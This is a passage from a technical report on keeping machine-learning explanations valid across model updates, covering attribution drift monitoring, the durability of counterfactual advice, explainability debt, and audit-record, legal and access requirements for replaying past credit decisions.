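Suppose the team retrains the model and gets f = a + 2b. With the original background, the same input now has attributions of 2 for a and 6 for b, instead of 4 and 3. The output falls only from 14 to 13, so a team that monitors outputs might not notice that the model now relies mainly on b.

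*Delta-Audit* (2025) describes a way to look for such changes. It runs one explanation method on both versions of the model with the same inputs, subtracts the old attributions from the new ones, and checks whether the differences are consistent with the change in output. With Shapley values, this check must also account for any change in the base value. Here the attributions rise by 1 in total, but the output falls by 1 because the base value falls from 7 to 5.

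Teams often take the background from the training data, so retraining on newer data changes both the model and the background. If the average of a also rises to 4.5, its attribution falls from 4 to 0.5. If we change the model first, it accounts for 2 points of that fall and the background accounts for 1.5. In the reverse order, the background accounts for 3 points and the model for 0.5. There is no single correct split, so an engineer should compute the attribution for all four combinations of old and new model and background before concluding that the model caused the change.

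### Refitting amortised explainers

An amortised explainer is trained to explain one particular model. Some, such as FastSHAP, learn from the model's outputs, while others, such as the text explainer in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), learn from Shapley values that a slower method has computed for the model. After the model is updated, the explainer still produces plausible attributions, but for the old model.

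Users would not be able to see this on the screen. Checking that the attributions add up to the right total may not help either, because FastSHAP always adjusts its values to match that total. It would be safer to run a slower method on a few dozen inputs after each update and compare the results.

Frequent updates also make amortised explainers much less efficient, because the explainer has to be retrained for each new model. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP took 11.6 hours to train and used less total machine time than KernelSHAP only after about 1,530 explanations. If the model changes every week, FastSHAP needs that many requests every week, or about 80,000 a year, to save time. A hospital making 500 requests a week would reach that number in about three weeks with a stable model, but with weekly updates it would use about three times as much machine time as with KernelSHAP. It would also have to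 delay each new model by 11.6 hours while the explainer trained, or go without fast explanations for that long.

Adjusting the old explainer may take less time than training a new one. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes explainers that train alongside an agent, a program that learns by trial and error. When the agent changes only slightly, the existing explainer should need only a small adjustment. If that adjustment took a tenth of the original training time, the hospital would break even at about 153 explanations a week. The demonstration used a small version of the game Mastermind. A bank that retrains its model from a new random starting point may also find that the explanations change more than they would after a slight update.

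### Advice that retraining can break

A counterfactual explanation is riskier to store than an attribution because people may act on it. "Earn £5,000 more and you will be approved" sounds like a promise, but it may no longer be true if the bank replaces its model before the applicant gets a raise. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that this could lead to mistrust and liability.

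The invented scoring rule from earlier shows how easily this can happen. It gave an applicant with an income of £30,000 and one missed payment a score of 3. If approval requires 4 points, another £5,000 of income is exactly enough. Now suppose retraining reduces the value of each £10,000 of income from 2 points to 1.9. At £35,000 the applicant scores 3.65, and the bank refuses them again because they now need an income of about £36,800.

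Counterfactual methods usually search for the smallest change that would flip the decision, so the altered case tends to land just past the decision boundary. Even a slight shift in that boundary can make the advice fail.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit). They made 200 altered versions of each network in eight ways: a new random starting point, resampled training data, deleted data, added data, some flipped labels, different training settings, a different architecture, and small random changes to the parameters. For each unfavourable prediction, they generated one counterfactual per method and tested it on all the altered networks.

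Counterfactuals from the standard method, which Wachter and colleagues introduced, survived only 52% (on the credit data) to 68% of the changes, depending on the dataset. The altered networks were still fairly similar to the originals, since retraining on resampled data changed only 4.9% of predictions on test cases. The counterfactuals were more fragile because they are right next to the decision boundary, while most test cases are some distance from it.

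These figures average over mild and severe changes. On the breast-cancer data, 96% of the standard counterfactuals remained valid after small parameter changes, but only 50% did after retraining from a new starting point. A bank that retrains fully should expect a rate closer to 50%. The experiment let the software alter any feature and did not include tree-based models, so the exact rates may not carry over to lending.

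### Making advice last

Kostrzewa and Zięba also tested methods designed to produce more durable advice. RobX makes many slightly altered copies of a proposed counterfactual and checks that the model's scores for them are high and consistent. Otherwise, it moves the proposal towards a training example that passes this check. RNCE searches for counterfactuals that remain valid under every parameter change within a small range. APΔS samples random parameter changes to find counterfactuals that are highly likely to remain valid.

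*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) introduced BetaRCE, which lets the user specify what kinds of future models to consider. In the benchmark, BetaRCE trained 32 models of the specified kind and required strong evidence that the proposed counterfactual would be valid for at least 90% of all such models.

The table shows some of the results. Distance is how much the person would have to change, averaged over all features. The times cover all four datasets and exclude preparation, such as training BetaRCE's 32 models.

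| Method | Survival, credit | Distance, credit | Survival, breast cancer | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Wachter) | 52.1% | 0.435 | 67.8% | 0.004 s |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 | 58.5% | 2.6 s |
| Nearest approved example | 83.1% | 0.858 | 94.8% | 0.004 s |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 | 97.0% | 0.016 s |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 | 98.5% | 0.001 s |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% | 0.030 s |
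| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.367 | 100.0% | 0.073 s |

RobX on its balanced setting was almost completely reliable, but its recommendations required 1.7 to 3 times as much change as the standard method's. On the credit data the ratio was 2.2, so advice to earn £5,000 more might become advice to earn £11,000 more. The strict setting increased the required change further with almost no gain in survival.

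However, durable advice does not always require a larger change. On the credit data, APΔS asked for less change than the standard method, and its counterfactuals still survived far more often. Most of the extra distance on that data went towards raising survival from about 95% to nearly 100%. But on the breast-cancer data, only 11% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived a new starting point. APΔS sets its safety margin by making a few small trial updates. These moved the parameters about six times as far on the credit data as on the breast-cancer data, which may explain the difference.

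APΔS is also slow. It took 3.9 seconds on average and failed to find an answer within 30 seconds for 43 of 3,093 requests. Such delays would be acceptable when preparing a refusal letter, but tiresome for a loan officer trying out several options.

Mathematical guarantees help only if they cover the kind of update the organisation will make. The guarantee for APΔS covers small random parameter changes, which altered fewer than 1% of test predictions in the benchmark. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) trains the classifier and its explainer together, so that the counterfactuals provably remain valid after small updates. A bank would have to adopt this approach when it builds the model, and the guarantee would not cover a complete replacement of the model.

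Durable advice may also be unfair. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, ran three other methods for durable advice on 39 datasets. They found that advice survives best in regions where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones in the training data, and these regions mostly reflect how the majority behaves. In most tests, more durable advice came with a wider gap between groups in how much people had to change. Someone with an unusual but sound financial history might have to imitate a typical borrower to get advice that lasts.

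Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the organisation should share the burden. Developers often train several models that perform about equally well, and they could release the one that honours the most past advice. If a randomly chosen new model would accept someone with probability p, the chance that at least one of k models accepts them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.52 and five models, this chance is about 97%, but it applies to one person, and the bank has to use the same model for everyone. If 1,000 people had followed its advice and each model's decisions about them were independent, the best of ten models would approve only about 54% of them. Real models differ in how many people they approve, so the gain from choosing among them should be larger. In the experiments, choosing from 10 or 100 models did help, especially when the initial survival rate was moderate, but some advice still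 failed. The bank would also need to check that it was not simply choosing the model that approved the most people.

A simpler remedy would be for the bank to give each piece of advice an expiry date and honour it until then, even if it has since changed its model. The bank would have to store the advice, recognise returning applicants and accept some loans that the new model rates as too risky. None of this requires a better explanation method, so the information systems diagnosis seems right here. But the obstacle is partly commercial, because someone has to cover the cost of honouring the advice.

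When places are limited, changes in the applicant pool can make advice invalid even if the model is not retrained. A university that admits the top 200 applicants has no fixed pass mark, so if many rejected applicants improve their scores as advised, the mark rises. A lender with a fixed threshold does not have this problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon and Radanović, 2025) models the case of limited places and proposes recommendations that should stay valid for a set period.

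### Alarms for attribution drift

Organisations can also monitor explanations to detect changes in a model's circumstances. A bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default, but it can compute attributions for new applications immediately. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) presents changes in attributions as an early sign that a model may be losing accuracy. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021) describes a related tool that can check for these changes on a schedule, as often as every hour.

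Clarify ranks the features by importance in the training data and again in live data. It then compares the two rankings with a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain:

NDCG = DCG ÷ iDCG, where DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

Here f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and a(f′ᵢ) is its importance in the training data. The ideal value, iDCG, is the same sum with the features in their training order. A score of 1 means the order has not changed, and Clarify raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90.

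*Feature attribution drift for models in production*, from the documentation for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of a college admissions model. In training, the feature importances are 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In live data the order reverses, so the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is 0.05 + 0.50 ÷ 1.58 + 0.70 ÷ 2 = 0.72. Dividing this by the ideal DCG of 1.04 gives a score of 0.69, which triggers an alert.

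Smaller reversals can fail to trigger an alert. If a model has two features with importances of 4 and 3, swapping them gives a score of 0.94, which is too high for an alert. A swap in a two-feature model triggers one only if the second feature was less than about 62% as important as the first. The measure also doesn't detect changes in importance that keep the order the same. If the SAT score's live importance fell from 0.70 to 0.51 while the grade average stayed at 0.50, the measure would still give 1.

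The alarm also depends on the background data. If every applicant's income rises by £5,000, the attributions for income change when measured against a fixed background. But if the bank also updates the background, each applicant is as far from the average as before, so the attributions stay the same and don't show the drift. A bank that wants current comparisons for its customers should therefore keep a second, fixed background for monitoring.

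An alert does not mean that the model has become less accurate. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) points out that a model may still perform well after a shift in an important feature. It adds that attributions can be unreliable on drifted data.

Buying such an alarm has become harder. Google has also offered attribution monitoring, but Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises new customers to run SHAP in their own pipelines and add attribution drift as one more measure. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* promises a replacement for attribution-drift detection but gives instructions only for data quality, model quality and bias. AWS does not explain the decision in detail, so it is weak evidence about demand, but more organisations will have to build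 this part of the system themselves.

### Explanation shift

A ranking discards much of the information in the attributions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) use all of it in *Explanation Shift*. They compute Shapley values for a held-out sample from the training period and for new data, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is treating the new cases much like the old ones. If it succeeds, its weights show which features have changed.

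This can reveal changes that other checks miss. Suppose f = a + b, where a ranges from 0 to 1 and b from 1 to 2, and the two ranges then swap. The outputs have the same distribution as before, but a now contributes what b used to. In another test, Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2. Separate checks on each feature found nothing unusual in 50,000 samples, but the Shapley values of a model that depended on the features' product clearly changed. The method also did not flag a shift in a feature that the model didn't use, whereas a check on the inputs would have raised a false alarm.

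They also trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, and applied it to 2018 data from elsewhere in the United States. The attributions for Puerto Rico differed most from those for California, mainly because of citizenship status. The test used no data on actual commuting times, so it does not show whether the predictions for Puerto Rico were worse.

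No method of this kind can detect pure concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same. In a recession, people with the same incomes and payment records may default more often. The model would give them the same scores and explanations as before, and both would now be misleading. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) acknowledges this limit. To detect the change, a bank still has to wait for defaults or find a substitute measure that is available sooner.

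### Explanations for data streams

Some models learn from every new observation, so they have no separate versions to compare. Muschalik and colleagues designed iSAGE to update its estimates as these models change. It estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy across many cases, but does not explain individual predictions.

For each new observation, iSAGE reveals the features one at a time in a random order and records how much each one reduces the model's error. It then updates the running estimate:

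new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest contribution

With α = 0.01, for example, the old estimate still has a weight of 37% after 100 observations and less than 1% after 500. With a larger α, the estimate responds faster but is noisier. To fill in missing features, iSAGE keeps a small store of past observations. Each new observation replaces a randomly chosen stored one, so old data gradually disappear.

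An alternative to iSAGE is to recompute everything over a window of recent data. Muschalik and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data streams with sudden changes and known answers. When changes were frequent, iSAGE's average squared error was 0.038, compared with 0.420 for a window of 1,000 observations, which needed 20 times as many model runs. The window did worse mainly because it mixed data from before and after each change, although it sometimes reached the new values sooner.

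In a test on electricity prices, one price feature had no values for roughly the first 20,000 observations. The importance scores showed when the model began to use it, which a chart of accuracy alone would not have shown. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022), an earlier method that estimates importance by shuffling a feature's values, detected the same change, but its scores are harder to interpret because they do not add up to the model's overall improvement in accuracy.

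Because iSAGE measures error, it usually needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. In electricity markets, outcomes are known within hours or days, but lenders have to wait longer. The method also overwrites its estimates of feature importance as it runs, so an organisation that may need earlier estimates has to save copies.

### Explainability debt

There is little evidence on how well this monitoring works in practice. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 contained no formal evaluation.

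A year-long study of explanations in a working system would therefore be valuable. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, reports one, on a fraud detector that handles 50,000 transactions a day. Pathak defines explainability debt as the set of decisions for which no available method gives a good enough explanation. The debt score is the share of such decisions in a weekly sample of 500. Each explanation gets a quality score:

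quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of the prediction's variation that the top eight SHAP features account for. Agreement measures how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the features, and stability measures how closely SHAP values match those for similar decisions a week earlier. A decision counts as debt if its quality is below 0.75. With coverage of 0.9, agreement of 0.5 and stability of 0.95, the quality is 0.79. If agreement falls to 0.3, the quality falls to 0.73 and the decision counts as debt.

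Tracking the share of decisions that an organisation can explain is useful, but this formula is a doubtful way to do it. SHAP and LIME can disagree even when both are correct. Measuring stability penalises a model that has just had a fault corrected, even though its explanations ought to change. A decision that really depends on 20 features scores lower on coverage. The formula also does not measure faithfulness directly or test whether an auditor could understand the explanation.

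Pathak's main claim is that debt grew so steadily that the company could have predicted its failed audit six months ahead. Pathak reports a slope of 0.008 a week, but the debt score in Pathak's table rises from 0.11 in week 1 to 0.23 in week 52, which is about 0.0024 a week. At 0.008 a week, the score would have reached about 0.52.

The forecast has similar problems. In week 26 the score was 0.17, and Pathak projected that it would pass the limit of 0.25 in week 50. At the reported slope, it would have passed the limit in week 36, and at the slope in the table, around week 60. Pathak counts week 52 as the actual breach, but the score that week was 0.23, which is under the limit.

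Pathak also attributes 78% of the debt to transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the total and had a debt score of 0.62. Those figures imply a contribution of 0.12 × 0.62 = 0.07, about a third of the overall score of 0.23. The weekly samples oversampled large transactions, but adjusting for that gives a contribution of 0.29, which is more than the overall score. The study covers one unnamed company, and Pathak has applied for a patent on parts of the framework. Until someone publishes the weekly data, the case study is not good evidence that explanations deteriorate at a predictable rate.

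## Audit records, access and legal duties

A bank that can explain every decision its software makes today may still be unable to show how it explained an earlier one. Suppose a bank in an EU country refuses a loan application in March 2026. It updates its model in June and August, and in December the applicant complains that the reasons in the refusal letter were wrong. The bank has to establish what reasons it gave the applicant and whether they were true of the model it used in March.

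The bank needs an audit record, which is the stored information from which it can reproduce and check a past explanation. The record has to include the letter, because rerunning the March model can show that income lowered the score most, but not that anyone told the applicant so. A copy of the letter isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't prove that what the bank wrote was accurate.

### What the law requires

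Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act calls whoever develops a system the provider and whoever uses it the deployer, so a bank that builds and uses its own model is both. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies separately. In the United States, Regulation B sets out what lenders must tell applicants they refuse, and bank regulators publish guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from faulty or misused models.

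| Rule | Kind of duty | What it involves | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Records | The system must be able to log events automatically | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | General description | The provider tells deployers how the system works and how to interpret its output | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight | Staff must be able to interpret, override and stop the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
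| AI Act, Article 26 | Records and oversight | The deployer keeps logs for at least six months and assigns competent staff | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Per-decision explanation | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but perhaps not to existing systems |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Per-decision explanation | The organisation explains how an automated decision used the person's data | In force |
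| US Regulation B | Per-decision reasons, and records | The lender gives its main reasons for a refusal and keeps the file for 25 months | In force |
| US model-risk guidance | General documentation | Banks document, validate and monitor their models | Revised in April 2026, not binding |

The AI Act dates apply to credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028, and Article 86 does not apply.

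None of these rules names an explanation method or requires an interactive tool. A bank could comply with all of them by writing clear letters and keeping good files, so the law is a stronger argument for audit records than for interactive explanations.

Article 12 requires logs, but it does not create a duty to explain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. A credit system's log could contain the time and score of each application but too little to reproduce an explanation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends much more, including a log of each prediction, unique identifiers for datasets, and a run number from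 which engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model.

Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. A bank can learn from these instructions how to read scores in general, but not why the model refused one applicant. Article 14 applies more closely to individual decisions, because the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. A feature attribution might help a loan officer do this, but the article does not entitle the applicant to see it.

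Under the six-month minimum in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a bank could have deleted its logs of the March refusal in September, three months before the complaint. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial-services law requires, so the actual retention period also depends on those rules.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Published accounts differ on when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, reports that the provisions for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, and these seem to include Article 86. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026.

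The official text supports the earlier date for Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe also notes that the Omnibus leaves the dates of other obligations unchanged.

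However, the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections. Article 111 also exempts operators of systems in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless they significantly change the design after that date. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, describes the exemption the same way. Read literally, the exemption would free the bank from Article 86 until it significantly changes its model's design after 2 December 2027. The June and August updates would not count because they came before that date.

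On that reading, Article 86 would apply to almost nothing before December 2027, and the August 2026 date would be pointless. The Omnibus preamble also explains the exemption mainly as a way for providers to keep selling an existing design, and does not mention people who ask for reasons. A court could therefore read the exemption more narrowly. The applicant in the example probably can't use Article 86 under either reading, because the bank made its decision before August.

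Where it applies, the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a loan officer makes on the basis of a model's output. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) summarises draft guidelines under which putting a person in charge would not take the system out of the high-risk category either. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively, which a list of "main elements" might not be.

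Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, as the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive does. Under the directive, member states were due from 20 November 2026 to let consumers request an explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involved automated processing of their data.

### Explaining what the software actually did

The GDPR is the applicant's best route to an explanation of the March refusal. In the leading case on the GDPR's right to an explanation, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found CK not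 creditworthy.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company therefore had to explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, including why that result differed from the score it had disclosed. A bank that answers the December complaint by running its August model would make a similar mistake, because it would be explaining a procedure it never applied to the March application.

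The court also ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court did not say that one would always be enough.

This right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The bank therefore needs to know what the loan officer did in March, and whether officers ever overruled the model. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering amendments to the GDPR in a second Omnibus.

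### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders must usually notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse, they must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B does not allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

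That commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. These choices of background data can produce different reasons.

Under the invented scoring rule from earlier, the applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment falls one point short of the pass mark of 4. Compared with the average of all applicants, the applicant loses 2 points on income and 1.5 on missed payments. If applicants who just passed average an income of 32,000 and 0.8 missed payments, the applicant loses 0.4 points on income and 0.6 on missed payments compared with them, so the main reason changes from income to missed payments. Both answers are legitimate, so the lender has to record which comparison it used, or it may later appear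 to contradict itself.

Lenders must keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. The rule does not specifically mention the model file or the background data, so a lender could keep everything on the list and still be unable to rerun the explanation if a complaint arrives after nine months.

The model-risk guidance concerns models as a whole. From 2011, the main document was SR 11-7, which called for banks to document each model so that someone unfamiliar with it could understand how it worked and its limits. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The two other federal bank regulators issued the same guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

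The new guidance is not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one regulator as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The consultancy KPMG says criticism can still follow if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law. It also says the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative ones. For now, Regulation B imposes the firmest duty on American banks to explain why they refused credit.

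Supervisors have doubts about the explanations themselves. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Managing Explanations* that methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. They note that most model-risk rules do not mention explainability directly but require documentation, validation and independent review, all of which are difficult if nobody can explain the model. Among other things, they suggest letting banks use a less explainable model if it performs better and has adequate safeguards, with tighter limits on models that determine how much capital a bank must hold.

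These doubts limit what an audit record can achieve. A bank could have perfect records of how it produced an explanation, and the explanation could still be unfaithful to the model.

### Replaying the March refusal

Suppose the bank in the example used the same scoring rule in March, with incomes in euros, and compared the applicant with all applicants. Its letter would therefore have given income (−2) as the main reason, ahead of the missed payment (−1.5).

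In June, the bank changed the rule to 1.5 points for every €10,000 and minus 4 for every missed payment. In August, it began counting missed payments over one year instead of three. The applicant's missed payment was two years old, so it no longer counts. The current software gives the original application 4.5 points and approves it. If the bank used that software to answer the complaint, it could not reproduce the refusal it was trying to explain.

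The audit record has to contain the six things that determine an explanation, as well as some details about the decision and what people saw.

| Field | Value in March | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 2 points per €10,000, minus 3 per missed payment | With the June rule, the missed payment becomes the main reason (−2, against −1.5 for income) |
| Code that prepares the input | Counts missed payments over three years | With the August code, the March model gives 6 points and approves the loan |
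| Input | €30,000 and one missed payment | The customer's file now shows €36,000, which gives 4.2 points and an approval |
| Pass mark | 4 points | If the pass mark is now 3, the refusal looks like an error |
| Background data | All applicants at the time | Compared with rejected applicants, both features count in favour (+1 and +3) |
| Method and library version | SHAP, with the exact release | A method that reports the effect of earning more gives +2 for income instead of −2 |
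| Settings | Number of samples and features, and any stored results the method reused | The replay may leave out a reason that the letter gave |
| Random seed | The number used | If the method samples, two similar reasons may swap places |
| Explanation as shown | The full letter | The bank can recalculate −2 but cannot show what it told the applicant |
| Recipient and time | The applicant, by post, with the date | The explanation may have reached only the loan officer |
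| Human role | The officer confirmed the refusal without changes | The bank cannot tell whether the decision was automated, and so which rights apply |

To replay the decision, an auditor first checks that the stored model, code and background data match the fingerprints in the record. The auditor then runs the March model on the March input, which should give 3 points, and applies the old pass mark. If the result is not a refusal, further checks are pointless. If it is, the auditor reruns SHAP, compares the attributions with the saved ones, and checks whether the letter described them fairly.

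Checking that the attributions add up to the score cannot replace the fingerprints, because this check does not detect missing or altered background data. With the right background, the average score is 6.5, and attributions of −2 and −1.5 bring it to 3. With the wrong background of rejected applicants, the average is −1, and attributions of 1 and 3 also bring it to 3.

A bank that saves only the finished attributions and the letter can repeat what it told the applicant, but it cannot answer a follow-up question from those records. If the applicant asks in December whether an income of €35,000 would have been sufficient, the bank has to run the March model again.

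Storage is a small part of the cost. A record with 30 inputs, 30 attributions and a letter takes up a few kilobytes, so a million records need a few gigabytes, and all decisions made with the same model version can share one copy of the model. Keeping old software running is harder. The bank can package the model with its libraries and test the package regularly, for instance by replaying 20 old decisions every quarter. If it rents the model from another company, the contract has to guarantee access to past versions.

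The bank must also be able to show that nobody changed the record after the complaint arrived. One method is to include in each record the fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an old record breaks every later link. An administrator who controls the whole file could still recalculate the chain, so the bank can regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside the organisation.

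### Who may see what

Not everyone who handles the complaint should see the whole record. Role-based access gives permissions to jobs instead of individuals, so an employee who moves from lending to marketing loses access to loan files. It also needs a rule that limits access by case, because a loan officer's job doesn't justify reading every customer's file.

The developer needs the model, the settings and the inputs to investigate a suspected fault, but not the applicant's name or address. The loan officer needs the explanations for their own cases and the ability to try small changes, but not the model file. The applicant should see their own data, the main reasons and what might have changed the result. The auditor needs to read all of this, see a log of who opened the record and when, and rerun the decision. Nobody in these roles should be able to edit an old record, especially the developer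 whose update is in dispute.

The software has to enforce these limits before it sends the data. If it sends everything and hides some of it on the screen, a user with modest technical skill can read the hidden data. The software also has to apply the limits to cached explanations. If an insurer's fraud investigator requests a detailed explanation and the claimant then asks about the same claim, a cache that ignores roles could give the claimant the investigator's version.

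A bank may also have to restrict its own auditors. The Omnibus allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when nothing else would work. They must limit access to authorised people, document that access and keep the data from other parties. The last condition could prevent a bank from giving the data to an outside auditor, who might have to send queries for the bank's staff to run.

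### Deletion and retention

The audit record contains personal data, which the GDPR does not allow organisations to keep longer than they need. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. If the applicant did so in October and the bank complied in full, it could not replay the March decision in December.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The bank can usually keep the record for as long as the applicant could still bring a claim, but not indefinitely just because it might prove useful. The AI Act does not settle the conflict, because data protection law takes precedence over its six-month minimum for keeping logs. The bank has to base the retention period on the time limits for complaints and claims in its country, and it should write down its reasons.

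Regulators can also interrupt a deletion schedule. The Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to order companies under its supervision to keep data and documents. The office does not supervise most banks' credit models, but a court or another authority may make a similar demand. The software therefore needs a way to suspend deletion for particular records.

The background data contain other people's records, so erasing one person's data can change another person's explanation. Suppose the bank used 1,000 past applicants with an average income of €40,000, and the data of one who earned €90,000 are then erased. The average falls by about €50, and the attribution for income changes only from −2 to −1.99. If the bank had used only ten applicants to save time, the average would fall to about €34,400 and the attribution would become −0.89. The missed payment might then replace income as the main reason.

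If the model is a plain weighted sum, the bank can keep the averages and delete the individual applicants' records. More complicated models need whole rows of background data. For these, it is better to use artificial applicants from the start, provided they represent the real ones well, because replacing real applicants with artificial ones later would change the old explanations.

Deleting a record also breaks the chain of fingerprints. The bank can instead encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The chain remains intact, but nobody can read the data. The fingerprints can still reveal information. With incomes in whole thousands up to €200,000 and between zero and ten missed payments, there are only 2,200 possible inputs, and a computer could try them all in a moment. The bank can avoid this by calculating the fingerprints from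 the encrypted data.

Organisations that use sensitive data to correct bias must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor can later read the results of a bias test and the reasons for running it, but cannot rerun it on the same people.

### Trade secrets

A full audit record would reveal most of how the bank's model works, and Dun & Bradstreet refused CK any further information on similar grounds. Austrian law supported the company by generally excluding access that would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot rule out such access in advance. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

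The bank may therefore need two versions of the same explanation. The applicant might receive a statement that an income of €35,000 would have been enough, while the court receives the model, the settings and the calculation. Both versions have to come from the same record, or the bank could repeat the discrepancy that caused problems in CK's case. The bank may also want to limit how many what-if answers each person can request, since enough answers would reveal the rule anyway.

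An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed a way for CK to check Dun & Bradstreet's explanation. Besides the formula and the values for each factor, the company would provide other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's own, calculated by the same rule. The Court of Justice did not require this, and the company would first have to submit other people's scores to the authority or court. For the March refusal, the comparison would cover September 2025 to September 2026, and the bank would have to leave out every score it calculated after the June update. It could do that only if it had recorded the model version for every decision, including those nobody disputed.

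## An architecture for explanation systems

To replay an old loan refusal, a bank needs consistent records of what was in use at the time across its model store, explanation software, customer files and access rules. Labarta and colleagues propose X-SYS, a reference architecture for organizing this work. A reference architecture is a reusable design for a class of systems. X-SYS sets out which parts each system should have, what each part does and how the parts exchange information.

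X-SYS is a plan rather than a program that can be installed. Like a standard hospital layout, which might put the operating theatres next to intensive care whatever the building looks like, it leaves many choices open. A team can run all the parts as one program on one computer, which is enough for a prototype, or as separate services on many machines. The team can also use any explanation method and any kind of database.

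### Four quality attributes

Labarta and colleagues start from four properties they want the whole system to have: scalability, traceability, adaptability and responsiveness (STAR). Each corresponds to a difficulty faced by the engineer with the skin photographs, who could not share the tool, had no record of model versions, could not easily add a second method and had to wait for LIME.

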